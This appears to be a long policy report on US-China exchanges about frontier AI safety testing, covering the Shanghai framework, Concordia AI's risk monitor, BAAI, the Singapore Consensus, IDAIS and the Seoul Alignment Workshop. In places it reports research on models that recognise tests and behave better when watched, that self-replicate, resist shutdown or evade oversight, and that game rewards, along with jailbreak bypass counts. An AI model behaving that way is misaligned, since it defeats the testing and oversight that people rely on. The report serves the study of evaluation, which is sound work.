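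### The closest American test

The Shanghai list partly overlaps with what US developers test. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically assess whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate advanced cyberattacks or carry out AI research on its own. Some also test for deception and attempts to undermine control. Of the seven Shanghai areas, only persuasion, self-replication and collusion lack a clear match among these tests. The Shanghai list does not include radiological or nuclear weapons.

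Both sides use biology benchmarks, which makes biology a good area for a closer comparison. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a common American method called relative assessment, in which the developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the developer can infer that it is probably no more dangerous than the old one. The Shanghai testers instead compared each model with a fixed threshold.

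The two methods can give different results for the same model. Suppose an earlier model scored 62% on a biology benchmark, and the developer decided after a long study with experts that its risk was acceptable. If a new model scores 58%, the relative assessment gives no reason for further testing. But if the yellow line is at 50%, the new model is in the yellow zone, as the old one would have been. If the new model instead scores 70% and the yellow line is at 80%, it is in the green zone, but the American developer has a reason to test further.

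Neither tester has made a mistake in these cases. The relative method takes few resources and makes good use of earlier work, but it depends on the developer having been right about the first model. A fixed threshold lets anyone compare models from different companies, but someone has to choose the number, and there is little evidence about which benchmark score corresponds to a real danger. Testers who want to exchange results would also have to share the earlier study or the reasoning behind the threshold.

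They would also have to say how they treated safeguards, because the American report covers capability but not methods for checking whether new safeguards work.

### From early warnings to a crisis

The private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination at the 2025 conference dealt with whom to tell when a model crosses a yellow line. Without that knowledge, the line is of limited use. Participants came from industry, universities, think tanks and international organisations in China, elsewhere in Asia, Europe and the Americas. Concordia AI's account gives no conclusions, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed a level of risk at which one country should warn another.

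The same six organisations held another workshop early in 2026, on managing AI crises, alongside the Munich Security Conference. Concordia AI describes it as a Track II workshop, meaning an unofficial dialogue, usually among experts who do not negotiate for their governments. Few Shanghai events have had such a visible successor. But both workshops were about what to do after a warning, and there is no public evidence that either changed how anyone tests a model.

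### An evening on evaluation in 2026

By July 2026, the conference included an evening session devoted to evaluation. This closed-door dialogue, held by CnAISDA on 18 July, drew members of conference delegations from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India. A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had warned that CnAISDA might find it hard to engage the United States because of CAISI's uncertain future, the US government's emphasis on opportunity over safety, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. The Americans' attendance suggests that these obstacles did not stop all contact.

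Andrew Yao opened the evening with his Tsinghua team's latest work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. Automated evaluation usually means that software, often another AI model, writes the tasks, runs them or marks the answers. This lets a small team test many models often, which human experts can't do. Its weak point is that the marking model may share a blind spot with the model under test. The same error will then appear in every run, and the scores will look reliable because they are consistent.

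Yao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse, long-horizon loss of control and cognitive erosion. "Long-horizon" refers to tasks that an AI system pursues over many steps, where a small early deviation may not show until much later. Cognitive erosion, the least familiar of the three to American evaluators, presumably means that people's thinking weakens as they rely on AI. An automated test could cover much of the misuse category in an afternoon, but researchers would probably have to follow people for months to detect cognitive erosion.

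The three main talks on evaluation covered different subjects, according to the account by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. Xu Wei of Tsinghua spoke about safety benchmarks, which test models. Xue Lan spoke about assessing national AI capability, and presented a new index on that subject at a separate forum the same day. The institute says the index uses data from 92 countries to estimate how well each turns computing power, data, talent and institutions into economic and social value. A high rank therefore does not show that a country's models would pass safety tests.

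Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Maturity models come from software engineering. The best-known one, from Carnegie Mellon University, rates an organisation's processes on five levels, from improvised to measured and continually improved. If the Shanghai model follows the same pattern, an assessor would ask whether a developer has a safety team, tests every release, records incidents and acts on what it learns.

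Such a rating is easier to share than a test result because the assessor can review procedures without publishing dangerous prompts. It is also easier for an unsafe developer to earn, since a developer with excellent paperwork may still release a model that helps someone make a weapon. A high rating would give foreign evaluators a reason to pay attention to the developer's own test results, but they would still need those results.

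The maturity model may matter beyond the conference. In March 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up an AI safety working group chaired by Zhou Bowen, with Wei Kai as a vice-chair. Concordia AI reported that TC260's priorities for the year, published on 4 April, included a maturity assessment for AI security. Zhou directs the laboratory that presented the model in July, and his working group is the one most likely to write the national standard.

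At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou had also called for ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results. In July, CnAISDA's guests discussed mutual recognition and the role of AI safety institutes. Three days earlier, at a seminar in Beijing, Pan Jianfeng of the Chinese security company 360 had asked for a single international benchmark system with mutual recognition.

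The Beijing seminar also showed why it will be difficult for American and Chinese laboratories to use each other's testing software. The Chinese authorities had just warned of a "backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after Anthropic acknowledged hiding tracking code in the tool to catch people copying its models. An unnamed security expert at the seminar called this "blatant targeting of China", as quoted in Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*. A Chinese laboratory that has followed this dispute will probably hesitate to install an American company's testing software, and Americans would have the same worry about software from Shanghai. Open code would help, since each side could read it before running it.

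### Concordia AI's forum and its risk monitor

Concordia AI's 2026 forum seems to have given less attention to test methods than the 2024 forum did. The summary of the forum in Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter highlights open weights, recursive self-improvement (AI systems that help build better AI systems) and global governance. Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure from frontier models. CnAISDA put the same subject in the title of its evening dialogue.

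Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform on 19 July, its main contribution to testing that week. The platform tracks models over time, which a single study like the 18-model report can't do. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and gave each model a risk index in each of four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

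The index evidently takes account of safeguards as well as capability. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models were among the most capable in the world, yet *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, an article on the first report, describes their risk as consistently low in all four areas. Three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, showed early peaks in cyber offence risk, which then declined.

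The highest index reached by any model rose over the year by 31% in cyber offence, 38% in biology, 17% in chemistry and 50% in loss of control. Because this measure is a running maximum, it can never fall. It would rise if one developer released a model riskier than any before it, even if every other developer improved. The measure is sensible for open-weight models, which stay in circulation after their developers have fixed the problem in a later version, but it is a poor guide to the typical model.

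This also explains how the maximum for cyber offence could rise by 31% in the same year that Shanghai AI Laboratory found all 18 models below its yellow line. The monitor measured the change in the riskiest model, while the laboratory tested whether any model had reached a particular level, and a model's risk can grow considerably before it reaches that level.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control was stagnating. This seems plausible, because a developer can train a model to refuse requests about nerve agents, but there is no similar set of requests to refuse if the model might deceive users without being asked to.

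According to the newsletter, the August update showed that risk indices had risen severalfold, far more than the 17% to 50% in the first report, and that several models had crossed a key threshold. More capable models may well be the main reason, but the platform had also just moved to version 2.0, and harder tests or a new scale can change an index without any change in the models. The simplest check is to run a 2025 model through version 2.0. If its index also jumps, much of the rise comes from the tests.

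This kind of monitor is probably the easiest Chinese evaluation for Americans to use, because it names model families and tracks American and Chinese ones on the same scale. It also depends on computing power, since every new model requires thousands more runs. Graylin and colleagues say Chinese organisations lack access to the best chips for activities including safety evaluation.

### Whether anyone changed a test

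The public accounts of these events include no example of someone changing a test after hearing a colleague from the other country. Private conversations may have had unrecorded effects, but other explanations account for the visible changes at least as well.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that include safety testing. AI Frontiers found that these closely mirror the commitments that developers from around the world had made at the AI summit in Seoul that May. The similarity is good evidence of foreign influence, but the Seoul text was public, so anyone could have copied it without going to a conference. Copying the text also guarantees little about what companies do in practice. When CAICT published 43 examples of how companies carry out the commitments, Concordia AI found the examples fairly generic. DeepSeek was missing from the second round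 in 2025, according to AI Frontiers.

The Shanghai framework is a mixed case, in which Zhou's laboratory probably combined its own idea with a format it had read about. Zhou had talked about yellow and red lines at the 2024 conference, before the Frontier Model Forum published its briefs on the components of such frameworks in November 2024 and on thresholds in February 2025. But both briefs came out well before July, and Concordia AI acknowledges that the framework resembles others elsewhere. Meserole's talk may have helped, but the framework would look much the same without it.

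CAICT's benchmark is the best place to look for an effect of the 2024 session, since Wei took part in the discussion. But the timing doesn't fit well, because CAICT's published results became narrower in 2025 and the broader version came 19 months after the session. By then there were also domestic reasons to broaden the benchmark. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, had warned at the 2025 conference about misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and TC260 had issued a new version of its AI safety governance framework in September 2025.

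The same caution applies to Chinese developers' actions after the 2026 conference. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter mentions a staged release of the model GLM-5.3 in September and curbs on cyber offence in Kimi, another Chinese model, in October. Conversations in Shanghai could have influenced either step, but so could Chinese regulators, who by then were warning about loss of control.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the 2024 forum that this kind of independent progress is worth having. He argued for "safety in parallel" over "safety by agreement", meaning that experts from the two countries would discuss good practice first and their leaders might agree on something later. On this view, who had an idea first matters little as long as both sides test for the same dangers. That is reasonable as policy, but it makes the value of the meetings almost impossible to measure.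 If Chinese and American tests become more alike, the meetings may have caused it, or both groups may have read the same papers and worried about the same models.

Joint work is better documented. Duan Yawen of Concordia AI, who chaired the 2024 panel with Song and Shao, co-wrote the 2025 AI Agent Index, which documents the technical and safety features of AI agents in use. Her organisation also ran a workshop in Paris on the risks of open-weight models with two US researchers, Stephen Casper and Rishi Bommasani. However, the index is a survey of products, and no public account traces either project back to Shanghai.

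Testing laboratories in other fields routinely check whether they can trust each other's results. An organiser sends them all the same sample, each analyses it without seeing the others' figures, and they then compare results and look for the cause of any gap. Open-weight models make this possible for AI. CAICT and an American university could download the same model, run the same 40 tasks with the same tools and number of attempts, and exchange their logs. If the model scored 20% in one test and 35% in the other, they would have a specific disagreement to resolve, and one would probably have to change its test.

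## The Beijing Academy of AI's annual conference

BAAI could supply the model for a comparison of that kind, since it has released more than 200 AI models for anyone to download, according to its own press release on its 2026 conference (Barchart, 2026). The institute is a non-profit and holds its conference every June. Scientists dominate the programme more than they do at WAIC, so an American who tests models has a better chance of meeting people who build and study them. But the US government added BAAI to an export control list in March 2025, so American visitors have to be careful about what they give its staff.

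### A scientific meeting with a city behind it

The institute began in November 2018 as the body responsible for carrying out the city of Beijing's AI plan, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Its leaders are scientists. The chairman, Huang Tiejun, is a computer science professor at Peking University, as Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes. The founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, joined HP Labs in Silicon Valley in 1995 and returned to China four years later, according to ChinaTalk. Zhang also attended the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing in March 2024.

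The 2019 conference drew 1,500 people, including more than 100 experts from the United States, China and five other countries. In 2026, more than 10,000 people attended in person over two days, and BAAI counted more than five million online viewers. The conference is still far smaller than WAIC.

The conference has a lower political rank than WAIC, as its opening ceremonies show. A vice-minister of science and technology and a vice-mayor of Beijing spoke in 2023, and the mayor, Yin Yong, spoke in 2025. In 2026 Huang chaired the ceremony, BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, reported on the institute's research, and two Turing Award winners gave keynotes. A safety researcher can therefore be a main speaker at the Beijing conference, which is hard to imagine at a ceremony designed around a head of state, as WAIC's was five weeks later.

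The two events still have much in common. Sinica's notes describe WAIC 2026 as less like an AI conference than a sector-by-sector survey of China's whole economy, but BAAI's conference also has a showroom. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* ("AI evolves faster as agents enter practical use") (郑, 2026) describes a reporter at the 2026 conference trying on glasses that pointed out abnormalities in a heart trace. A humanoid robot played table tennis. More than 40 chief executives, founders and chief scientists of AI companies attended.

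### From 2023 to 2025: alarm, levels and two Canadians

AI risk was a particular focus of the June 2023 conference, which included a forum on safety and alignment. An open letter published less than three months earlier helps explain this focus. In it, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The institute's president, Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), spoke at the conference, as did Stuart Russell of Berkeley. China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* reports that some of the more than 200 scholars and practitioners took part online, so Tegmark and Russell may not have travelled to Beijing.

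Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke by video. In his best-known remarks, he appealed to Chinese researchers to help with alignment, which he said would need the best minds from around the world. Such an appeal can encourage people to work on safety, but an evaluator in the audience would have needed more specific information, such as how OpenAI decides that a model has failed a test.

In 2024 Huang presented a timetable for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking, with a risk attached to each level. He returned to it in his closing talk in 2026, which Huanqiu's *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026) ("The 2026 BAAI Conference closes, showing AI's move from the digital to the physical world") summarises:

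- **Level 0:** AI thinks less well than people do. Huang considers this stage over. Its main risk was that people would misuse AI.
- **Level 1:** AI thinks better than people do. Huang believes this is happening now and leaves people a choice between giving up the effort and "rational trust".
- **Level 2:** AI also surpasses people physically, around 2035, and they can no longer control it by physical means.
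- **Level 3:** AI becomes conscious.
- **Level 4:** AI becomes aware of itself, and humans may become an inferior species.
- **Level 5:** AI leaves human knowledge and the design of the human brain behind, and may explore the universe on its own.

These levels are much less useful to testers than the yellow and red lines in Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework. A model might beat most mathematicians in an exam but fail to book a train ticket, and Huang's summary includes no rule for deciding whether such a model has reached Level 1. Levels 3 and 4 are even less useful because scientists have no accepted test for consciousness.

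The order of the levels is also questionable. Huang places the loss of physical control around 2035, after AI gets capable bodies, but a program without a body could escape control by copying itself to machines that its operators can't reach. The Shanghai laboratory already tests for this by checking whether the copy is running on the other machine, which doesn't require knowing whether the model is conscious.

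Huang's scheme may matter more for public opinion than for testing. Logogram argues that the views of prominent scientists like him are among the most authoritative that ordinary Chinese readers will have heard on AI's effects on society. A reader who remembers only the timetable might conclude that losing control of AI won't be a problem until the 2030s.

The two keynote speakers at the 2025 opening, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, both work in Canada. Bengio had chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by experts from many countries, published that January, which covered the limits of current tests. Inviting him put safety on the main stage, though no American employer was represented there. Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025) lists the conference's themes as basic theory, applications, industrial innovation and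 sustainable development. The list does not mention safety, which could fall under sustainable development along with many other subjects.

### Safety in June 2026

The conference opened on 12 June 2026 with keynotes by Whitfield Diffie and Andrew Barto. Diffie is an American pioneer of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He attended in person and spoke about what the spread of AI agents means for security and trust. Barto, a professor emeritus at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

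BAAI's press release says that Diffie came to Beijing. It describes Barto's talk but doesn't say whether he attended in person, so he may have spoken by video. Barto discussed how interaction could shape the next generation of AI systems, and CGTN (2026) reports that he saw promise in combining deep reinforcement learning with what scientists are learning about the brain's reward systems. Neither man's reported remarks deal with how to test a model, but both men's subjects are relevant to testing because a tester has to find out whether an agent can be tricked into trusting the wrong instruction or has learned to collect its reward without doing the task.

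CGTN and BAAI both list AI safety among the conference's topics, but it is unclear whether safety had its own forum. Huanqiu reports three forums on agents, up from one the year before, three on world models and robots, and new forums on education and neuroscience. Safety may have come up mainly in the agent sessions, because agents can do more damage than chatbots, but speakers presenting agents they had just built may have preferred to discuss capabilities.

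A panel on foundation models discussed recursive self-improvement and agreed that self-evolving AI might become a catalyst for further advances. Of the five panellists BAAI names, four work in China and one, Bo An, works in Singapore. By contrast, Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework lists uncontrolled AI research by AI systems as one of its seven areas of severe risk.

BAAI also launched AREX, an agent that helps with research, from reading the literature to designing experiments and writing the paper. A safety test of such an agent could ask it to improve a small AI model using a fixed amount of computing power, and compare the result with what a human researcher achieves using the same amount. If the agent did much better, the testers would want to know whether it stays within the computing limit when it isn't monitored.

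Huanqiu's list of more than 20 leading international institutions at the 2026 conference includes Meta, Nvidia, Harvard and MIT from the US. Huanqiu also says experts from Stanford spoke about AI and neuroscience. The list doesn't show how many people each institution sent, or whether any of them test models professionally.

### What BAAI tests

BAAI's best-known evaluation tool is FlagEval, a platform for testing AI models that it launched at the 2023 conference. FlagEval organises tests by the ability tested, the task and the scoring metric. To test reading comprehension, for example, a tester might set multiple-choice questions about a passage and count the correct answers. The tester could then add spelling mistakes to the passage and measure how far the score falls, which shows how robust the ability is.

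This approach suits general abilities such as comprehension and reasoning, and it gives safety evaluators useful background. A model that can't follow a long set of instructions probably can't run a complicated cyberattack either. But a high reading comprehension score doesn't show whether the model would help an attacker, so FlagEval serves a different purpose from the Shanghai laboratory's tests of dangerous capabilities.

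Outsiders can repeat such a test more easily if the questions are multiple-choice, because two teams will mark the answers the same way. Open-ended answers require judgment. If BAAI's markers accept a partly correct answer and an American team's don't, the two teams will report different scores for identical text.

In 2026, BAAI presented a medical agent that reads magnetic resonance scans of the heart. Wang said it matched the diagnostic accuracy of the top cardiovascular doctors at Beijing's Anzhen Hospital, BAAI's partner in the project. An agent can have high overall accuracy and still miss a dangerous condition. If 5% of patients have the condition, an agent that never reports it can still be right about it in 95% of cases. To judge Wang's claim, outsiders would need to see the errors for each disease, how the doctors worked and which patients the test included. They might not get the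 scans themselves, since hospitals have to protect patients' privacy.

### What an American can share with BAAI

The US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025. The list covers foreign organisations whose activities the US government considers contrary to its national security or foreign policy. Anyone sending a listed organisation goods, software or technology covered by US export rules needs a licence, even for ordinary items that most other Chinese buyers could receive without one. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to meet BAAI's staff, speak at its conference or accept a fee, unlike the Treasury's SDN list, which bans most dealings with those on it.

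Public information falls outside these export rules. A presentation counts as public if the conference is generally open to people interested in the subject, and a speaker can send slides to the organisers beforehand if the aim is to make them public. An American can therefore explain a published benchmark on stage in Beijing, including its scoring method and its flaws.

However, giving a BAAI engineer a copy of unreleased testing software after the talk could require a licence. The speaker could usually avoid the problem by publishing the code for everyone. The same rules give university researchers some protection for work they are free to publish and intend to publish. A company engineer with confidential test tools has much less protection. The restriction applies mainly in one direction, because the listing doesn't stop Americans from downloading BAAI's models and testing them in the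 United States.

Private meetings raise harder legal questions. BAAI is a founding member of CnAISDA, which plans to continue research on frontier safety evaluation and cooperate more with foreign institutions, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. An American laboratory that wanted to give CnAISDA unpublished test software would have to ask whether BAAI's staff would have access to it. The law is therefore more restrictive for private exchanges of tools that would let two laboratories repeat each other's tests than for public talks, where evaluators tend to be least candid.

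Diffie, an American, still came to Beijing about 15 months after the listing took effect, but he had become a visiting professor at Zhejiang University in 2018 and may be unusually comfortable working with Chinese institutions. Some American employers may have advised their staff not to go, but there is no clear public evidence that the listing reduced attendance. The keynotes alone are not enough to tell, since the two speakers in 2025 worked in Canada and would not have needed an American employer's permission.

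## Invitation-only scientific meetings in Shanghai, London, Singapore and Seoul

Most people attend WAIC or BAAI's conference to listen. The organisers of an invitation-only meeting choose all the participants, usually between twenty and two hundred people, and expect many of them to contribute. A group of that size can work through a draft text together, unlike an audience of 10,000. The organisers can also seat an American who writes cyber tests next to a Chinese researcher who does the same job, whereas the two would meet only by chance at WAIC.

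### Why organisers choose third countries

Three such meetings in 2026 took place outside the United States and China: in London in April, Singapore in May and Seoul in July. One attraction of a third country is easier entry. Singapore lets American and Chinese citizens visit briefly without a visa, though Chinese scientists need one for Britain.

With a neutral host, neither side has to appear as the guest of the other's government, either. Singapore is neutral between the two countries but has its own reasons for holding these meetings. Teo (2026) said in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* that Singapore couldn't outspend the biggest investors in AI and would focus on creating an environment of trust. She also worried that countries might come to rely on AI systems they don't control and can't fully inspect. Such a country benefits from any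 test that outsiders can check, regardless of who built the model.

Meeting in a third country should also attract less publicity, although the difference is easy to exaggerate, since the Singapore organisers published a group photograph and the names of more than 100 contributors. The discussion stayed private, and the list comes with a statement that the contributors were not necessarily giving their employers' views. That probably makes it easier for a company's researchers to get permission to attend.

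The main drawback of meeting outside China is less access to Chinese officials. After the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) meetings in Beijing and Shanghai, the scientists presented their conclusions to senior Chinese officials and company executives. In Venice, they presented them to a group of policymakers and a former president of Ireland. This difference matters little for comparing test methods but a lot for influencing Chinese policy.

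### How the Singapore document came about

Singapore held its second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety at a hotel on the island of Sentosa. The main conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, although the event page from IMDA, the government agency behind it, also lists 17 May (*International Scientific Exchange 2026*). More than 100 people from 13 countries took part. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which resulted from the meeting and appeared in July, sets out what the participants think safety researchers should work on next.

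The writers started from the 2025 edition. They added proposals from the *International AI Safety Report* and other recent work on research priorities, then sent the draft to a 14-member steering committee and all the participants. After several rounds of written and in-person comments, they settled on a text meant to contain only points of broad agreement. The published version doesn't list what they removed. Experts from both countries had a chance to object to each published proposal, but they may not all support it.

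Five members of the steering committee are from Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhang Ya-Qin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. Four are from American ones: Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The other five work in Canada and Singapore. The three lead writers were Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI.

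The other contributors include many people who test models or work for developers. Two are from CAICT, four are from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one each is from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. Among the American companies, Anthropic has two contributors, and OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have one each. The list gives employers but not work locations, so some of the Chinese companies' staff may be based in Singapore.

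The Singapore participant list includes nobody from DeepSeek, and nobody from CAISI or any other part of the US government. The British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office all had people there. An engineer from CAICT could therefore have compared methods with Anthropic's researchers, but probably not with the US government's testers.

The first exchange, on 26 April 2025, was about the same size, with over 100 experts from 11 countries, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that the Paris AI summit had left a false impression that people disagreed about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to show otherwise. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) called the first edition a "living document", and the organisers updated it a year later.

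The 2025 edition divided safety research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which means preparing society for the failures and misuse that the other three don't prevent. Its companion report on managing the risks of AI agents draws on what developers already do and covers rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU.

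### What the Consensus says about testing

Casper and Mindermann's most practical recommendation is that each test report specify the system version, the test environment, the task, what counts as success and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. The report should also explain why the observed behaviour matters for safety. This information would allow another team to repeat most tests. To comply, CAICT would have to start naming the models it tests.

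The main new problem since 2025 is evaluation awareness, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. The Consensus suggests removing the cues that reveal a test and monitoring for suspicious behaviour during it. Removing the cues is difficult because a practice network with three computers and no employees' files looks artificial to anyone who has seen a real company's network.

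Testers also tend to underestimate the worst a model can do, because the worst behaviour they find is only a lower limit. In one large competition, people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products. Testers can get closer to the true worst case by giving the model tools, testing it without its safeguards, and making small changes to its internal weights. But according to the Consensus, no established method gives high confidence about the worst case.

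The document recommends assessing loss of control by measuring the abilities a model would need for it, such as copying itself to another machine or resisting shutdown. Its citations include two studies on self-replication by Pan Xudong of Fudan University and colleagues. It presents these results as early evidence about separate abilities and does not claim that current systems could escape human control altogether. Officials who want to define serious loss of control could start from this list of behaviours, but they would still have to set a threshold for each.

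### What rivals can safely share

Casper and Mindermann use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that competitors can share at little risk to themselves. They compare this to how Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but collaborate on safety information and standards. Their AI examples include risk thresholds, evaluations of dangerous capabilities, risk-management standards and some verification methods.

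The case for sharing information is strongest for thresholds. If Shanghai AI Laboratory told Anthropic where it had set its yellow line for biology and why, Anthropic would learn almost nothing that could help it build a better model. The two could then argue about whether the line was in the right place.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share, because attackers could use the test prompts. The document makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property, but this doesn't fully cover such prompts, since they may have no commercial value. It describes only "certain" risk evaluations as suitable for sharing and leaves others to determine which.

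One proposal, double-blind evaluation, could let rivals test each other's models while sharing very little. The tester can't access the model's parameters, and the developer can't see which tests are run. If CAICT wanted to test an unreleased American model, the developer would load the model onto a secure system, CAICT would load its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. The Consensus says such methods are known to be possible but that much of the engineering remains. Neither side is likely to accept a system run in the other's country. Singapore would be a good choice to run it, because it is already setting up a scheme to accredit independent AI testers.

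Teo said that there had been offers to fund research projects from the Consensus, but did not name the donors or the amounts.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

IDAIS is smaller and more senior than the Singapore exchange. Four of the scientists on that exchange's steering committee, Yoshua Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first dialogue in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit co-founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, supports the series and takes no money from AI companies, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The group met in Beijing in March 2024 and in Venice that September, where the Berggruen Institute co-hosted the meeting.

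A dialogue usually lasts two to four days. Participants discuss technical and political questions, draft a joint statement and, at several meetings, present it to officials or other influential people. In Venice the sessions covered early warning thresholds, safety institutes and ways to verify developers' claims about their models. In the first four statements, collected in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories called for measures including red lines, emergency agreements between governments and proof of safety from developers. In the fifth, they warned of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks and asked leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test for both, as Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) ("Preventing AI-driven attacks from causing widespread harm to society") reports.

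The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue from 22 to 25 July 2025. Its subject, deception by AI systems, is close to testers' work, and it drew more of them. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of CAICT and Pan Xudong of Fudan signed for the first time. The American signatories included Russell, Tegmark, Gillian Hadfield and Sam Bowman of Anthropic.

BAAI's leaders were prominent at the earlier dialogues. Three of them signed in Beijing and two in Venice. None signed in Shanghai, where the meeting took place four months after the US government put BAAI on its Entity List, and nobody from BAAI is on the 2026 Singapore list either. The US listing may have made organisers cautious, but the Shanghai co-hosts also had several of their own people among the signatories, which left fewer places for an institute from Beijing.

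The lists of signatories aren't reliable records of attendance. Geoffrey Hinton signed the Venice statement after taking part remotely, according to Portside. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not among the signatories of its statement.

The London dialogue took place at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 17 to 19 April 2026. The University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted it. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says all four founders attended. It doesn't mention a meeting with officials like the ones held in Beijing and Shanghai.

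### Seoul, July 2026

The Seoul Alignment Workshop was closer to an academic conference. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation in Berkeley, held it on 6 July 2026 alongside ICML, one of the three largest machine-learning conferences. Nearly 200 people came, and FAR.AI later posted recordings of talks online. *London Alignment Workshop* lists earlier workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco and London.

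Researchers from mainland Chinese institutions took part in the Seoul workshop. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's own account, describes talks by Changyi Li of Fudan, Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua and Jiayu Shen of Alibaba. It doesn't break down the audience by country, so it is unclear how many others came from China.

Noam Brown of OpenAI showed how a test can hide a large difference between two models. GPT-5.5 scored 82% on a cyber test and its predecessor 79%, but the older model had spent longer reasoning before it answered. The gap was much larger when testers gave both models equal amounts of reasoning. The newest models also keep improving past tens of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so testers can't simply wait until the score stops rising. Brown proposes testing at several token budgets and extrapolating. For example, if a model scores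 20% on a small budget, 35% on one ten times larger and 50% on one ten times larger again, a developer with a 60% threshold shouldn't call it safe based on the first result alone.

Li presented AutoControl Arena, a system that builds test situations automatically. Ordinary code runs the parts that must behave predictably, such as a file system, while a language model writes the story around them. An AI agent then acts in the situation, and the system audits its actions. Li's group checked the method by reproducing failures that AI laboratories had already seen. Models that looked safe in normal conditions often failed under pressure, and more capable models sometimes did worse.

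A talk by Lu Wang of the University of Michigan suggests a possible weakness in this method. She found that models follow their developer's instructions more often as the stated chance of being watched rises. If an agent in Li's system detects that a machine wrote the scenario, it may behave better than it would in real use. Passing the test would then be weaker evidence that the agent is safe, though the failures Li found would still count. FAR.AI's account doesn't record whether the two discussed this.

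Dong proposed checking each step of an agent's work. An agent can give the right diagnosis for a bad reason, and a test that marks only the final answer will miss this. He also divided loss of control into a misaligned goal, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade oversight, and argued that the danger comes from all three together. A tester could measure each one separately, much as the Singapore Consensus recommends.

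Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio AI described a way to test models that match or beat the experts who write biology tests. Her group asks the model to predict the result of a real experiment from its set-up. The answer comes from the laboratory, so the test doesn't depend on experts agreeing, and the model can't have read the result during training because it is unpublished.

Shen described Alibaba's public specification of how its models should behave, which has 43 guidelines. The company can check whether a model follows individual clear rules, but Shen said that testing a model against the whole document remained an unsolved problem.

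The closest thing to a joint test was a six-month study by South Korea and Singapore of whether AI agents leak data, which Myuhng-Joo Kim of South Korea's AI safety institute reported on. Each side ran the same 12 scenarios through its own testing system, and both found that an agent can complete a task perfectly while leaking sensitive information. Kim spoke on a panel about global perspectives with people from the EU, Britain and the United States, but nobody from a Chinese institution.

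### Do the same people attend everything?

The published lists allow a rough check of whether a few senior people go to all of these meetings, as critics could reasonably suspect. The Singapore document names 115 people, excluding its secretariat, and FAR.AI's account names 26 who spoke or moderated in Seoul. The table omits the London signatories.

| Group | How many recur |
|---|---|
| Signatories of the Shanghai dialogue, 2025 | 21 of 32 had signed an earlier IDAIS statement |
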